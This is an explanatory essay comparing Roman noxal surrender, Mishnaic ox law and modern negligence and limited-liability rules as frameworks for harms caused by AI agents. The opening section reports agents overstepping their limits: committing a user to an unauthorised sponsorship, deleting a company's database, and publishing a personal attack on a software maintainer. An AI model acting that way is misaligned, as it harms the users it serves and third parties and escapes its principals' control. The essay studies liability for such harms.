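# Owner surrender and bounded liability as models for harms caused by autonomous agents

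## When something owned acts for itself and does harm

Owner surrender and bounded liability are two old legal answers to who pays when something a person owns acts for itself and does harm. Under owner surrender, the owner may hand over the ox or slave that did the damage instead of paying compensation. Under bounded liability, the owner pays, but only up to a set limit, such as the value of a ship or the contents of a fund. Related rules make full liability depend on what the owner knew beforehand, for instance that a dog tended to bite. Legal scholars have recently returned to all these rules because of AI agents, software that carries out tasks on someone's behalf with little supervision.

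Harm done with a hammer can be traced to the person who swung it, but an ox can gore someone unprompted. Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, describe the same difficulty in Roman businesses that slaves ran for their masters. The master could not predict or closely supervise what the slave would do, and a dissatisfied customer could not sue the slave, who had no legal personality. If the owner neither ordered nor foresaw the harm, the loss has to fall either on the owner, who did nothing wrong, or on a stranger who had no part in causing it.

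Roman slaves were human beings, as able to think and suffer as their owners, and slavery wronged them. The liability rules determined what owners owed outsiders, and slaves had no say in them. An owner could hand over a slave as he could an ox.

### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as buying goods, writing files or running code, without a person approving each step. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) contrasts agents with earlier chatbots, which produced text or images and left a human to decide what to do with them. Engineers build an agent around a language model, adding a way to split large tasks into smaller ones, a memory, and connections to outside tools such as search engines or payment systems.

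*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents. To qualify, a product had to do most of a task unaided, use tools at least three times in a row in pursuit of a general goal, be able to change things on a computer and not just converse, and handle vague instructions. Nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Thirteen were platforms on which businesses set up agents for their own office work.

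That pattern matters for liability because it separates people whom older law could usually treat as one owner. The developer trains the model, the deployer puts an agent built on it to work, and the user gives the agent a task. These may be three different parties. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, adds those who supply the training data, adapt the model to a particular job or write the software around it. The Commission thinks it is currently unclear which of them owes a duty to the person at the end of the chain.

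What counts as the agent is also less clear for an AI system than for an ox. Model weights are the stored numbers that make up a trained model, and an instance is one running copy of the model with its own task and memory. A developer can run thousands of instances from the same weights at once, for deployers who don't know of one another. "The agent that did the harm" might therefore mean one instance, which may have stopped running before anybody complained, or the weights that all the instances share.

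### The purchasing-agent case

A hypothetical small firm deploys a purchasing agent, built on a developer's model, to keep its warehouse stocked. The firm gives the agent an account holding $200,000 and lets it place orders without approval.

Two incidents occur that nobody at the firm asked for. In the first, the agent commits the firm to buying far more stock than it can use or sell, and the supplier, who filled the order in good faith, wants to be paid. In the second, the agent gets into the database of a company with which the firm has no dealings and corrupts it, costing that company $1,000,000 in repairs and lost business.

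Both incidents resemble real cases. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While Heyneman slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

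Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported that Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, erased the data of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, and caused an outage of more than 30 hours. The parallel is only partial, because PocketOS was using the agent itself. Yao discusses another case, from February 2026, in which the target was an outsider. A coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer after the project rejected the agent's code, and the agent's operator had not read the post before it was published.

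### Contract, delict and the grounds of liability

The supplier's claim arises from a contract. The supplier chose to trade with the firm, and before shipping it could have asked for a deposit or phoned to check an unusually large order. The database company's claim is in delict (called tort in common-law systems), a wrong that obliges the wrongdoer to compensate the victim even if they had no contract. The database company had no chance to bargain for protection and probably did not know that the firm existed.

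Roman law distinguished claims over a slave's contracts from claims over a slave's delicts. Heine and Quintavalla explain that in the early period a master was not bound by his slave's contracts but was liable for his slave's delicts. Traders grew reluctant to deal with slaves on those terms, and the praetors, the magistrates in charge of litigation, gradually gave traders ways to sue the master.

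In contract, modern law starts by treating software as a tool. Kolt cites the leading American summary of agency law, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, though only "at present". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise concludes that an agent's order binds the deployer if the agent is the deployer's instrument and acts within its scope. The over-ordering dispute would depend on the second condition. The firm plainly authorised the agent to buy stock, but it is harder to say whether the firm authorised this much, and the supplier could see only an order.

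The database company's main route to compensation is a negligence claim, which requires showing that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable harm. The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot that injures an infant after an enormous number of tests in which it never hurt anyone. The injury could still be foreseeable, because courts do not require that anyone foresaw the exact mechanism, and even a very small risk can count. The claim is more likely to fail on the question of reasonable care, because makers who took every reasonable precaution breached no duty and owe nothing. The same reasoning would clear a firm that chose a well-tested purchasing agent and set sensible permissions, leaving the database company with its loss. The Commission calls this a "liability gap", but adds that plenty of harm done by humans also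 goes uncompensated, so a gap is not automatically a defect.

Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant was careless or meant any harm, and modern law reserves it for certain activities and products. It may not cover an agent that exists only as software. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (Whittaker, 2026) summarises a legal statement written by leading technology barristers and published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for new technology. The barristers think the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes strict liability for defective products, covers AI inside a physical product such as a robot but probably not AI that is purely software.

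Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong because of their relationship. The standard example is an employer's liability for an employee. In Oliver Wendell Holmes's *Early Forms of Liability* (1881), the opening lecture of *The Common Law*, a baker's driver runs somebody over while delivering hot rolls, and the baker has to pay however carefully he chose the driver. English law requires a legal person to have committed the wrong, even if an AI agent seems to play the same role as the baker's driver. Whittaker reports the barristers' conclusion that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system itself does. An employer can still be liable for a human employee who uses AI wrongfully.

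Under California's AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability merely by pleading that the system acted autonomously. Yao points out that the statute does not settle how developer and user should divide the loss.

### What a limit on liability does to the victim

Suppose the law did make the firm liable for the corrupted database, but only up to the $200,000 in the agent's account. The database company would collect $200,000 and bear the other $800,000 of its $1,000,000 loss itself. A limit on liability moves part of a loss from the owner to the victim without reducing the total.

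Poverty has the same effect even when no rule limits a party's liability. A party is judgment-proof when it is too poor to pay the damages a court would award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this problem with a formal model of accidents. If the firm had only $300,000 and no insurance, unlimited liability would bankrupt it and still leave the database company $700,000 short. Under ordinary company law, the shareholders would not usually have to make up the difference.

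The limit also weakens the owner's reason to be careful. Suppose the agent has a one-in-fifty chance each year of doing $1,000,000 of damage to a stranger, and a safeguard costing $10,000 a year would prevent it. The expected damage is $20,000 a year, so the safeguard is worth buying. A firm that is liable for all the damage, and can pay for it, will buy the safeguard. But if the firm's liability is capped at $200,000, it expects to pay only $4,000 a year, so it saves money by going without.

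One argument for limiting liability is that a merchant who puts part of his property into a risky venture should stand to lose only that part. People who would otherwise keep their money at home may then invest. Holmes reports that American legislators made this argument in 1851, when Congress allowed shipowners to settle most maritime claims in full by surrendering the vessel and its pending freight earnings. Millon, in *Piercing the Corporate Veil, Financial Responsibility, and the Limits of Limited Liability*, accepts that encouraging investment is the best explanation of limited liability for companies, but calls limited liability a subsidy that the company's creditors pay for. A supplier that knows of the limit can charge more or insist on cash. The victim of a delict, such as the database company, cannot, so the cap is much easier to justify for the supplier's claim than for the database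 company's.

### Four questions for every rule

Any rule about harm done by an owned thing has to settle four points, and rules that look alike often differ on one of them.

1. What triggers liability? Ownership alone may be enough, or the victim may have to prove carelessness, or knowledge of a danger.
2. Who pays? It could be whoever owned the thing when it did the harm, whoever owns it when the victim sues, or somebody who merely had it in use. With AI agents the candidates include the developer, the deployer and the user.
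3. How much at most? The maximum may be the full damage, a fixed sum, the value of the thing, or the contents of a fund.
4. What happens to the thing that did the harm? The owner may keep it, the victim or the state may take it, or someone may destroy it.

Ordinary negligence is a useful baseline. A party whose carelessness causes harm must pay for it, with no cap below the full damage. The thing that did the harm is unaffected, so a purchasing agent that corrupted a database can keep placing orders unless the firm switches it off or a court orders the firm to do so.

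### A timeline of the rules

Ancient and medieval lawmakers gave very different answers, especially to the last question. Holmes traced much of this history from the Bible and Rome to the English courts.

| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| c. 1750 BC | Laws of Hammurabi: an owner who ignores an official warning that his ox gores pays a fixed sum if it kills. |
| 1st millennium BC (exact date disputed) | Exodus: the community stones an ox that kills a person, and the owner goes free unless he had warning. |
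| 451 BC | Twelve Tables, Rome: the owner of an animal that does damage surrenders it or pays. Roman lawyers applied the same choice to slaves and children. |
| 2nd–1st century BC | Peculium, Rome: a trader can sue a master on a slave's contracts, up to the amount of the fund that the slave manages. |
| c. AD 500 | Salic Law of the Franks: the owner of a domestic animal that kills a man pays half the blood money and gives up the animal for the other half. |
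| Late 9th century | Laws of Alfred, England: the owner of cattle that wound a man hands over the beast or settles. |
| Middle Ages | Maritime law: a shipowner who gives up the ship and its freight owes nothing more for the master's wrongs. |
| 13th century | Deodand, England: the Crown takes the object that caused a death, or its value. |
| 1333 | An English judge states that an owner who promptly offers up the dog that killed a neighbour's sheep owes nothing further. |
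| By the 17th century | Scienter rule, England: the keeper of a normally harmless animal is liable without fault only if the keeper knew of its dangerous tendency. |
| 1846 | Parliament abolishes the deodand. |

The older way of thinking had not quite died out by 1846. Holmes notes that a lawyer in England could still seriously argue then that a monkey which had bitten someone had stopped being anyone's property when it escaped, so there was no owner to sue.

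## Noxal surrender in Roman law: pay the damages or hand over the wrongdoer

Under noxal surrender, the Roman form of owner surrender, an owner whose slave had committed a delict could hand the slave over to the victim instead of paying the damages. A lawsuit in which the owner had this choice is called a noxal action. The word "noxal" comes from *noxa*, the word for the wrongdoer in the *Institutes* (translated 1913), an introductory textbook that the emperor Justinian issued in 533 and gave the force of law.

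Most of the detail survives in Justinian's *Digest or Pandects* (translated 1932), a collection of extracts from earlier jurists issued in 533. Its chapter on noxal actions draws heavily on Ulpian and Paul, who wrote in the early third century. Gaius's *Institutes of Roman Law* (1904 edition), a second-century textbook, covers the subject more briefly and preserves some older rules.

### From the wrong to the surrender

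Suppose a slave called Stichus carelessly kills a neighbour's two mules while his owner is away and knows nothing about it. A statute called the lex Aquilia sets the damages at the highest value the animals had in the past year, which here is 50 gold pieces. Stichus would sell for 30.

The neighbour sues the owner. Ulpian explains in the *Digest* that if the owner does not want to defend the case, he has to hand over Stichus. If he defends it, the two sides join issue, a formal step that defines the dispute and sends it to a judge. If the judge finds for the neighbour, he orders the owner to pay 50 or surrender Stichus. Surrender makes the neighbour Stichus's owner permanently.

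An owner who cares only about money will surrender Stichus, losing 30 instead of 50. The neighbour gets a slave worth 30 and bears the other 20 himself. If the mules had been worth only 20, the owner would have paid and kept Stichus. In general, if the damages are D and the slave is worth V, the owner loses the smaller of the two, and the victim bears a loss of D − V whenever D is larger.

Damages could easily exceed a slave's value, because the penalty for theft was a multiple of what the thief took. The *Institutes* puts it at double for ordinary theft and four times for a thief caught in the act. If someone caught Stichus stealing a dish worth 20, the penalty would be 80.

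The limit applied to each claim separately, so an owner who kept paying could lose more than the slave was worth. In a passage preserved in the *Digest*, Gaius considers a slave who wrongs the same person several times. An owner who surrenders the slave over one wrong is free of that person's other claims too, while one who pays for the first wrong is still liable for the next. If Stichus wronged someone twice, with damages of 20 each time, paying for both wrongs would cost his owner 40, while surrendering him at the first lawsuit would cost 30.

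Surrender put Stichus in the power of the neighbour he had just injured. Under the *Institutes*, if he could find enough money to compensate his new master in full, he could ask the praetor to free him, even against the master's will. Read literally, the text required the whole 50, although the neighbour had already received Stichus himself.

### The claim follows the slave

The neighbour sues whoever owns Stichus now, even if someone else owned him when the mules died. If the owner has sold Stichus, the buyer must pay or surrender him. If the owner has freed him, Gaius explains, the noxal action ends and the neighbour sues Stichus directly. Conversely, when a free man does harm and later becomes somebody's slave, his new master must pay or surrender him.

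According to Ulpian, these claims had no time limit and lasted as long as the owner could surrender the slave. A buyer could therefore lose a slave over something the slave had done years before the sale. In Julian's opinion, an owner who abandoned the slave was free of the claim, because the slave immediately stopped belonging to him.

If the victim became the slave's owner, for instance by buying him, he could not bring a noxal action, because he would be suing himself. The two rival schools of Roman jurists disagreed about what happened if he later sold the slave. Gaius reports that his own school thought the claim was permanently extinguished, while the other thought it was only dormant and revived on the sale. Justinian's *Institutes* adopts the view of Gaius's school.

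### Having the slave "in his power"

An owner could be sued only if he had the slave "in his power", which Ulpian defines as being able to produce the slave in court. An owner whose slave had run away or was abroad did not have him in his power, so the victim had to wait. Paul adds that an owner who has lent a slave, or left him in somebody's care, still has him in his power. The victim therefore had to sue the owner, not the borrower, even if the borrower was giving the slave his daily tasks.

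A person who wrongly believed he owned the slave could also be a defendant, as could someone who held the slave dishonestly. Gaius thought it absurd to make honest possessors defend these actions while exempting robbers.

The requirement gave owners a reason to lie. Under the praetor's edict, if an owner denied having the slave in his power, the victim could either make him swear to it or sue him without the option of surrender. To win that suit, the victim had to prove that the owner had the slave in his power or had got rid of him by fraud, for example by telling him to run away. The owner then owed the full damages. In the example, a false denial would raise what Stichus's owner stood to lose from 30 to 50. Paul let an owner take back a denial until the parties joined issue, and reports that another jurist, Octavenus, would sometimes allow it even later, for instance if the owner was very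 young.

Julian states that the claim ended if the slave died before the parties joined issue. The neighbour would then get nothing for his mules, however rich the owner was.

### The owner who knew

These rules assume that the owner did not know about the wrong. Ulpian writes that if a slave kills someone with his owner's knowledge, the owner owes the full damages, because the law regards the owner as having done the killing himself. If the owner did not know, he should lose no more than the slave.

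An owner "knew" in the legal sense only if he knew about the act and could prevent it. Paul gives two examples of a master who does not "know" because he cannot stop what he sees. In one, the slave does damage on the far side of a river, against his master's wishes. In the other, the slave is already claiming his freedom and ignores his master. Both jurists mean knowledge of the particular act. In these passages, they do not discuss an owner who merely knew that his slave had a bad character, or who ought to have been watching.

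A knowing owner also lost the other protections that came with a noxal action, as the rules in the *Digest* show:

| | Owner did not know | Owner knew and could have prevented the act |
|---|---|---|
| Most he can lose on one claim | The slave | The full damages |
| He sells the slave | The buyer answers for the claim | He remains liable |
| He frees the slave | The freed slave answers for the claim | He remains liable, and so is the freed slave |
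| The slave dies before the parties join issue | The claim ends | He remains liable |
| The owner dies | His heir answers, as the slave's new owner | His heir is not liable for what he knew |

Victims had to be careful about how they sued. Paul discusses a victim who alleges that the owner knew, says nothing about surrender, and loses because the owner did not know. The victim cannot then bring an ordinary noxal action, because a court has already decided the matter, but he may switch from one kind of claim to the other while the first trial is still running.

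### Was the slave then excused?

The jurists disagreed about whether a slave was still answerable for a wrong that his owner knew about. According to Ulpian, the early second-century jurist Celsus thought it depended on the statute. Under the Twelve Tables of 451 BC, a slave who stole or did damage with his owner's knowledge still gave rise to a noxal action, and the owner was not liable in his own right. Celsus thought the Tables required slaves to disobey their masters in such cases. Under the later lex Aquilia, the owner was liable in his own right and the slave was not answerable. Celsus thought this statute excused the slave for obeying because his master would have put him to death if he had refused.

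Ulpian accepts this for a slave who acted on orders, but he sees no excuse for a slave whose owner merely failed to stop him. He prefers Julian's view that the owner's liability is an extra burden on the owner and does not clear the slave. The victim may then choose between the two claims, though Paul insists that the victim cannot collect on both.

The disagreement would matter if, for example, Stichus's owner watched him kill the mules, did nothing, sold him and then went bankrupt. Under Celsus's view, the neighbour could claim only against the bankrupt former owner, while under Julian's he could also demand that the buyer pay or surrender Stichus. Celsus's view is kinder to the slave, and his reason for it takes into account what a slave could safely refuse to do, which jurists rarely consider in these texts.

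### Several victims, several owners, several slaves

An owner can surrender a slave only once, even if the slave has harmed several people. Suppose Stichus, a slave worth 30, has caused one person a loss of 50 and another a loss of 40. Ulpian considers whether the owner should surrender him to both victims or to whoever sued first. He decides that Stichus goes to the victim who first obtains judgment, and that the other cannot enforce a later judgment against the old owner. The second victim therefore gets nothing from the old owner, whereas dividing the 30 in proportion to the losses would have given about 17 to the person who lost 50 and 13 to the person who lost 40. Ulpian also rejects a solution that would have made the owner promise to defend the first victim against the others, a promise presumably meant to cover claims they might bring against the first victim as Stichus's new owner.

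Paul is more willing to let two claimants share the slave when they jointly owned the damaged property. A court can order the owner to surrender the slave to both of them together, and if only one receives the slave, he must transfer a share to the other.

If a slave had several owners, the victim could sue any one of them for the whole amount. Once that owner had joined issue, he had to surrender the entire slave, not just his own share, or pay in full, and then settle accounts with his fellow owners. If all the owners had known of the wrong, each owed the full damages and could not surrender the slave instead.

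Suppose only one co-owner knew of the wrong, and the innocent one surrenders Stichus to the neighbour. Paul thinks it unjust that surrendering a worthless slave should also free the guilty co-owner. The neighbour can therefore sue the guilty co-owner, but must deduct the value of the slave he received. If the damages are 50 and the slave is worth 30, he can recover the remaining 20, so he is fully compensated even though the innocent co-owner gives up only the slave.

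Slaves could also have charge of other slaves. In Paul's example, your slave is captain of a ship, and a sailor who is the captain's own under-slave does some damage. The court treats the captain as if he were a free man who owned the sailor. You surrender the sailor, who counts as part of the captain's peculium, the fund that you let him manage. But if the captain ordered the damage or knowingly allowed it, the noxal action concerns the captain, and you must surrender him or pay. If the damages are 50, the sailor is worth 10 and the captain is worth 80, the captain's order or knowing permission raises what you stand to lose from 10 to 50.

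An owner could also face excessive liability when several of his slaves stole something together. Each thief owed a separate penalty, even if another had already paid. If five slaves stole a dish worth 25, five double penalties would come to 250. The praetor's edict, which Paul discusses, limited the victim to what he would have recovered from a single free thief, which is 50 counting only the penalty.

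Sabinus and Cassius, two first-century jurists, thought that surrendered slaves should count towards this total at their value. An owner who had already handed over two slaves worth 30 each would then have nothing more to pay. Julian added that the calculation should include whatever the victim could recover through a separate personal action, as well as the double penalty. An owner could claim the benefit only if the slaves belonged to the same household when they stole, not if he had later brought them together from different households.

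### Revenge or a limit on the owner's loss

Gaius justifies noxal surrender by saying it would be unjust for the wickedness of a slave or child to cost the owner or father more than the wrongdoer's body. Justinian's textbook repeats this reason for slaves, and Scott's translation of *The Institutes* (1932) expresses the limit in financial terms, as what their bodies "are worth". On this account, the owner owes damages in principle, and surrender limits what he can lose. Gaius does not explain why it is just for the victim to bear the rest.

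In *Early Forms of Liability*, Holmes argues that surrender came before payment, the reverse of this account. The victim originally wanted revenge on whoever had hurt him, and the lawsuit was a way to get hold of the offender. Payment was allowed later, as a privilege for an owner who preferred to buy off the victim's revenge and keep his slave.

The revenge theory explains several rules that look strange if surrender is just a limit on a debt. On this theory, liability follows the offender to an innocent buyer because the victim wants the offender himself, and it ends when the offender dies because there is nobody left to punish. The theory also fits Celsus's report that the Twelve Tables allowed only a noxal action even when the master knew of the wrong, since the master's knowledge would have mattered little under an older law aimed at the slave.

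The strongest support is Gaius's statement that if the slave has died a natural death, the defendant in a noxal action can satisfy the judgment by surrendering the body. Fragments of an ancient commentary on Gaius, found at Autun in France, discuss whether hair and nails count as parts of the body. A dead slave was worth nothing to the victim, so the rule makes no sense as compensation. Holmes compares the rule with a story in the historian Livy. The Samnites, a people at war with Rome, had decided to surrender a man who had broken a truce, but he killed himself first, so they sent his body.

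Revenge is a much worse explanation for the rules on group thefts, co-owners and slaves earning their freedom, which treat the slave as an asset and the victim as a creditor. Someone who wanted revenge on five thieves would want all five, but the edict stopped him once he had received what one free thief would owe. He would also have no reason to give credit for a slave's market value before suing a guilty co-owner, and he would not want a slave to be able to earn his freedom by paying compensation.

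In *The Roman Law of Slavery* (1908), Buckland accepts that the system began in private vengeance but finds that the jurists who worked out its details show no knowledge of that origin. As the money became more important, surrender lost its vindictive purpose, and some jurists came to regard payment as the main obligation. Holmes himself describes this pattern as common in law. A rule outlives its original reason, people think of a new one, and the rule gradually changes to fit it. Vengeance better explains why the claim follows the slave and dies with him, while the limit on loss better explains what the jurists added later.

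### The surrender of children

A Roman father had legal power over his children, including adult sons, and could surrender them too. Gaius still treats this as current law. He reports a dispute over how many times a father had to transfer a son to the victim. Gaius's school held that one transfer was enough, while others required three because the Twelve Tables required three transfers before a son left his father's power.

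By 533, fathers no longer surrendered their children for wrongs the children had committed. Justinian's *Institutes* says people had rightly come to reject the practice as inhumane, and it limits noxal actions to wrongs by slaves. It reasons that a father who surrendered his son would suffer more than the son did, and that decency forbade handing over a daughter. Victims could instead sue a son personally for what he had done. The same textbook says elsewhere that slavery is contrary to nature, but it defends the surrender of slaves as entirely reasonable.

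### The angry slave in the Mishnah

Jewish law, by contrast, exempted masters from liability altogether. The Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from about AD 200, records an argument about this between two Jewish groups, the Sadducees and the Pharisees (Posen Library, *Pharisees and Sadducees Debate Halakhah*). The Sadducees complain that the Pharisees hold an owner liable for damage by his ox or donkey, but not for damage by his slave. They argue that an owner has a duty to make his slave keep the religious commandments but no such duty for his ox, so if he must pay for damage by the ox, he should certainly have to pay for damage by the slave.

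The Pharisees reply that a slave, unlike an ox, has understanding. If a master angered his slave, the slave could burn another person's stack of grain, and the master would have to pay. The rabbis who recorded the exchange sided with the Pharisees, who always get the last word, according to the Posen Library's notes. In *Baba Kama*, a later rabbinic discussion of damages in the Talmud, the Babylonian rabbi Rav Ashi says that a slave provoked by his master might burn crops and make the master pay "day by day".

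This objection is strongest against unlimited liability. Under the Roman rule, an owner who knew nothing of the fire could hand over the slave who started it, so a slave's spite could cost him no more than the slave's value, though that might still be a heavy loss if the slave was a skilled craftsman. The Pharisees' example is also awkward for their argument, because the master provokes the slave, but the exemption leaves the loss with a neighbour who provoked nobody.

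*Bava Kamma 4a-b* (2016), a commentary on the Steinsaltz website, sets out an alternative to the view that the rule was meant to protect masters. On this account, the master is exempt because the slave can think for himself and is personally responsible. That fits another passage of the Mishnah, in *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 8 Mishnah 4*, which says that slaves who injure others do not pay at the time, because they have no money, but do pay later.

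The medieval jurist Maimonides, cited in the Steinsaltz commentary, requires a slave to pay for earlier damage once he is free and has the means. A neighbour who had lost 50 would therefore receive nothing at first, whereas a Roman victim would have received a slave worth 30. The neighbour might eventually recover the whole 50, but normally only if the master, who owed him nothing, freed the slave.

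## Liability for animals: the goring ox, Roman pauperies and the scienter rule

A Roman master lost the option of surrendering his slave if he knew what the slave was doing and could have stopped it. For harm done by animals, lawmakers often considered whether the owner already knew that his ox gored or his dog bit. The oldest surviving rules of this kind come from Mesopotamia.

### The goring ox

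The Laws of Eshnunna, a kingdom east of the Tigris that Hammurabi of Babylon conquered, made an ox's owner liable if the local authorities had told him it was prone to goring and he failed to guard it. He had to pay 40 shekels of silver if the ox killed a free man and 15 if it killed a slave.

Under Hammurabi's laws, which L. W. King translates in the Ancient History Sourcebook, an owner must pay if he knows his ox gores, neither binds its horns nor ties it up, and it kills someone. He pays half a mina (30 shekels) for a free man and a third of a mina (20 shekels) for a slave. The preceding law allows no claim when an ox kills someone while walking along the street. King thought that law was about a person who pushes an ox and kills it, but modern scholars read the ox as the killer.

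Exodus is harsher on both the ox and the owner:

| A free person dies | Owner had no warning | Owner had a warning and did not restrain the ox |
|---|---|---|
| Eshnunna | No rule survives | Owner pays 40 shekels |
| Hammurabi | No claim | Owner pays 30 shekels |
| Exodus | The community stones the ox, and the owner goes free | The community stones the ox, and the owner dies too unless he pays a ransom |

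For the death of a slave, Exodus fixes the payment at thirty shekels, which go to the slave's master.

In the two Mesopotamian collections the warning was a formal notice, which was easy to prove and avoided arguments about what the owner privately suspected. It is less clear what a warned owner had to do. *The Goring Ox in Near Eastern Laws* (Yaron, 1966) compares the wording of Hammurabi's laws, where the owner did not screen the ox's horns or tie it up, with that of Exodus, where the owner "did not keep him in". None of these laws covers an owner who ties up the ox with a good rope that then breaks. Some later rabbis would excuse an owner who had taken proper precautions, but Rabbi Eliezer held that the only way to guard a known gorer was to slaughter it.

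The Laws of Eshnunna set the same payments for a vicious dog as for a goring ox, but a man faced death if the authorities had told him that his wall was about to fall and it killed someone because he did not strengthen it. The owner of the animal and the owner of the wall both knew of the danger and did nothing. This weakens the explanation that an owner is less to blame for what his animal does because an animal, unlike a wall, has a will of its own. The text attributes the rule about walls to a royal decree, so the difference may only reflect a king's reaction to one shocking accident.

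When an ox killed another ox, its owner could be liable without a prior warning. Under the Laws of Eshnunna, the two owners split the price of the live ox and the carcass of the dead one. Exodus has the same rule in nearly the same words, and Yaron argues that the Near Eastern laws on goring oxen are historically linked.

Suppose each ox was worth 200 and the carcass is worth 50. The live ox and the carcass are together worth 250, so each owner takes 125 and loses 75. The rule works badly when the oxen had different values. If an ox worth 600 kills one worth 100 and the carcass is worthless, each owner takes 300, and the owner of the dead ox is 200 better off than before. Exodus adds that if the ox was a known gorer and its owner did not keep it in, he must replace the dead ox and may keep the carcass. In the first example that would cost him 150, the whole loss.

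### Half damages and full damages in the Mishnah

The rabbis of the Mishnah kept the distinction between oxen with and without a record of goring, but they replaced the division of the two oxen with a payment based on the damage. An ox with no record is *tam* (innocuous), and an ox with an attested habit is *mu'ad* (forewarned). In Sefaria's translation of *Mishnah Bava Kamma*, the tractate on damages, the owner of a tam pays half the damage, and only out of the proceeds of selling that ox. The owner of a mu'ad pays for all the damage, from the best of his property.

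If the damage is D and the ox is worth V, the owner of a tam pays the smaller of D/2 and V, while the owner of a mu'ad pays D. Suppose an ox worth 200 does 500 of damage. Half the damage is 250, more than the ox is worth, so the owner of a tam pays 200 and the victim bears the other 300. The owner of a mu'ad pays 500. In an example from *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 3 Mishnah 9*, a tam worth 100 dinars kills an ox worth 200, leaving a worthless carcass. Half the damage is 100, exactly the tam's value, so the victim takes the whole tam.

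For oxen of equal value, the calculation gives the same result as dividing them. In the earlier example, half of the 150 in damage is 75. The calculation also removes the windfall, because the owner of the ox worth 600 now owes only 50.

An ox became mu'ad through testimony about its goring. In *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 2 Mishnah 4*, Rabbi Yehuda requires testimony that it gored on three different days, while Rabbi Meir accepts three gorings on any number of days. Suppose an ox worth 200 gores three times in one afternoon and does 500 of damage the next morning. Its owner owes 500 under Rabbi Meir's rule and 200 under Rabbi Yehuda's. An ox could also lose this status. Rabbi Yehuda requires three days without goring, while Rabbi Meir requires that children be able to pet and play with the ox safely.

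An ox's record applied only to the habit that the witnesses had described. An ox with a record of goring other oxen could still be tam towards people. If an ox had a record of goring on the Sabbath, its owner paid full damages for an attack on the Sabbath and half for an attack on a weekday.

No record was necessary for some kinds of harm. Every ox eats crops and breaks things as it walks, so the Mishnah treats all oxen as forewarned about eating and trampling. A record mattered for goring, pushing, biting, kicking and crouching on things to damage them, which were unusual in an ox. Wolves, lions, bears, leopards and snakes counted as forewarned even before their first attack. One rabbi made an exception for tamed animals, but not for snakes.

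According to Hadran's *Bava Kamma 15*, a summary of a later discussion in the Talmud, Rav Papa regarded the half damages owed by the owner of a tam as ordinary compensation, but the discussion ends by classifying them as a fine. In principle an owner with no warning owes nothing, and the fine exists to make him watch his animal. Only courts in the land of Israel could impose fines, so a victim in Babylonia could not get a judgment for half damages. If he seized the payment himself, though, the courts there let him keep it. They could also order the owner to stop the animal from doing more harm.

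The fine does encourage care before the first attack. Suppose an ox worth 200 with no record has a one-in-ten chance of doing 500 of damage, and a stronger gate costing 15 would prevent it. The owner expects to pay 20 without the gate, so he buys the gate. He would not buy it if owners without a warning paid nothing. The incentive is still too weak, because the expected damage is 50. A gate costing 30 would be worth building, but this owner would not build it.

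Different rules applied when an ox killed a person. Under *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 4 Mishnah 5*, the court put the ox to death whether or not it was forewarned, but only the owner of a forewarned ox paid a ransom. If the victim was a slave, the ox's owner paid the slave's master thirty sela, a silver coin, even if the slave was worth only one dinar.

### Pauperies: pay or surrender the animal

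Pauperies is the Roman term for damage done by a four-footed animal without human fault. Ulpian explains in Justinian's *Digest* that an animal cannot do wrong, because it lacks reason. Under the Twelve Tables, the owner still had to pay for the damage or surrender the animal. The praetor's courts later allowed a similar claim for damage by animals that were not four-footed.

A Roman owner could surrender the animal and owe nothing more, even if he knew it was dangerous. Ulpian's typical cases, taken from the earlier jurist Servius, are a horse that habitually kicks and an ox that habitually butts. Under Exodus or the Mishnah, the owner of such an ox would have faced severe liability if he had been warned about it. If the Roman owner's own carelessness had contributed to the damage, however, the victim could sue him for the full loss under the lex Aquilia.

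For an animal worth 200, the Roman and rabbinic rules compare as follows:

| Damage | Rome: pay or surrender | Mishnah: tam | Mishnah: mu'ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 300 | 200 | 150 | 300 |
| 500 | 200 | 200 | 500 |

For an ox with no record of goring, the Roman rule gave victims more when the damage was less than twice the animal's value. At or above that amount, both systems gave the victim the whole animal or its price.

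Much of the procedure was the same as for slaves, including the effect of a sale. If a third person killed the animal after the parties had joined issue, the owner could no longer surrender it and had to pay for the damage, unless he assigned the victim his claim against the killer.

### Conduct contrary to the animal's nature

Ulpian limits the action to damage that an animal does "contrary to its nature". He and other jurists apply this test to a series of cases:

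| What happened | Who is liable |
|---|---|
| A horse kicks someone who is patting it | The horse's owner, who may surrender it |
| A horse kicks because somebody has hurt it | The person who hurt it |
| A horse sniffs at a mule, and the mule kicks and breaks the groom's leg | The mule's owner, who may surrender it |
| An animal drops its load on someone because the driver overloaded it | The person at fault for the overloading |
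| A vicious dog breaks away from a handler when a stronger person could have held it | The handler |
| One animal provokes another into doing damage | The owner of the animal that provoked it |
| Two rams fight, and the one that started the fight dies | Nobody |

"Nature" here has to mean the nature of the species. An ox that habitually butts people is following its own nature when it does so again, but its owner is still liable because oxen in general are supposed to be docile.

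The test also separates the animal's own behaviour from other causes. The injured horse kicked because it was in pain, as any horse might have done, so the victim has to claim against the person who caused the pain. This distinction is not always easy to draw. The jurist Alfenus held the mule's owner liable without explaining why, although the mule was also reacting to something. His reason was presumably that an ordinary mule tolerates being sniffed.

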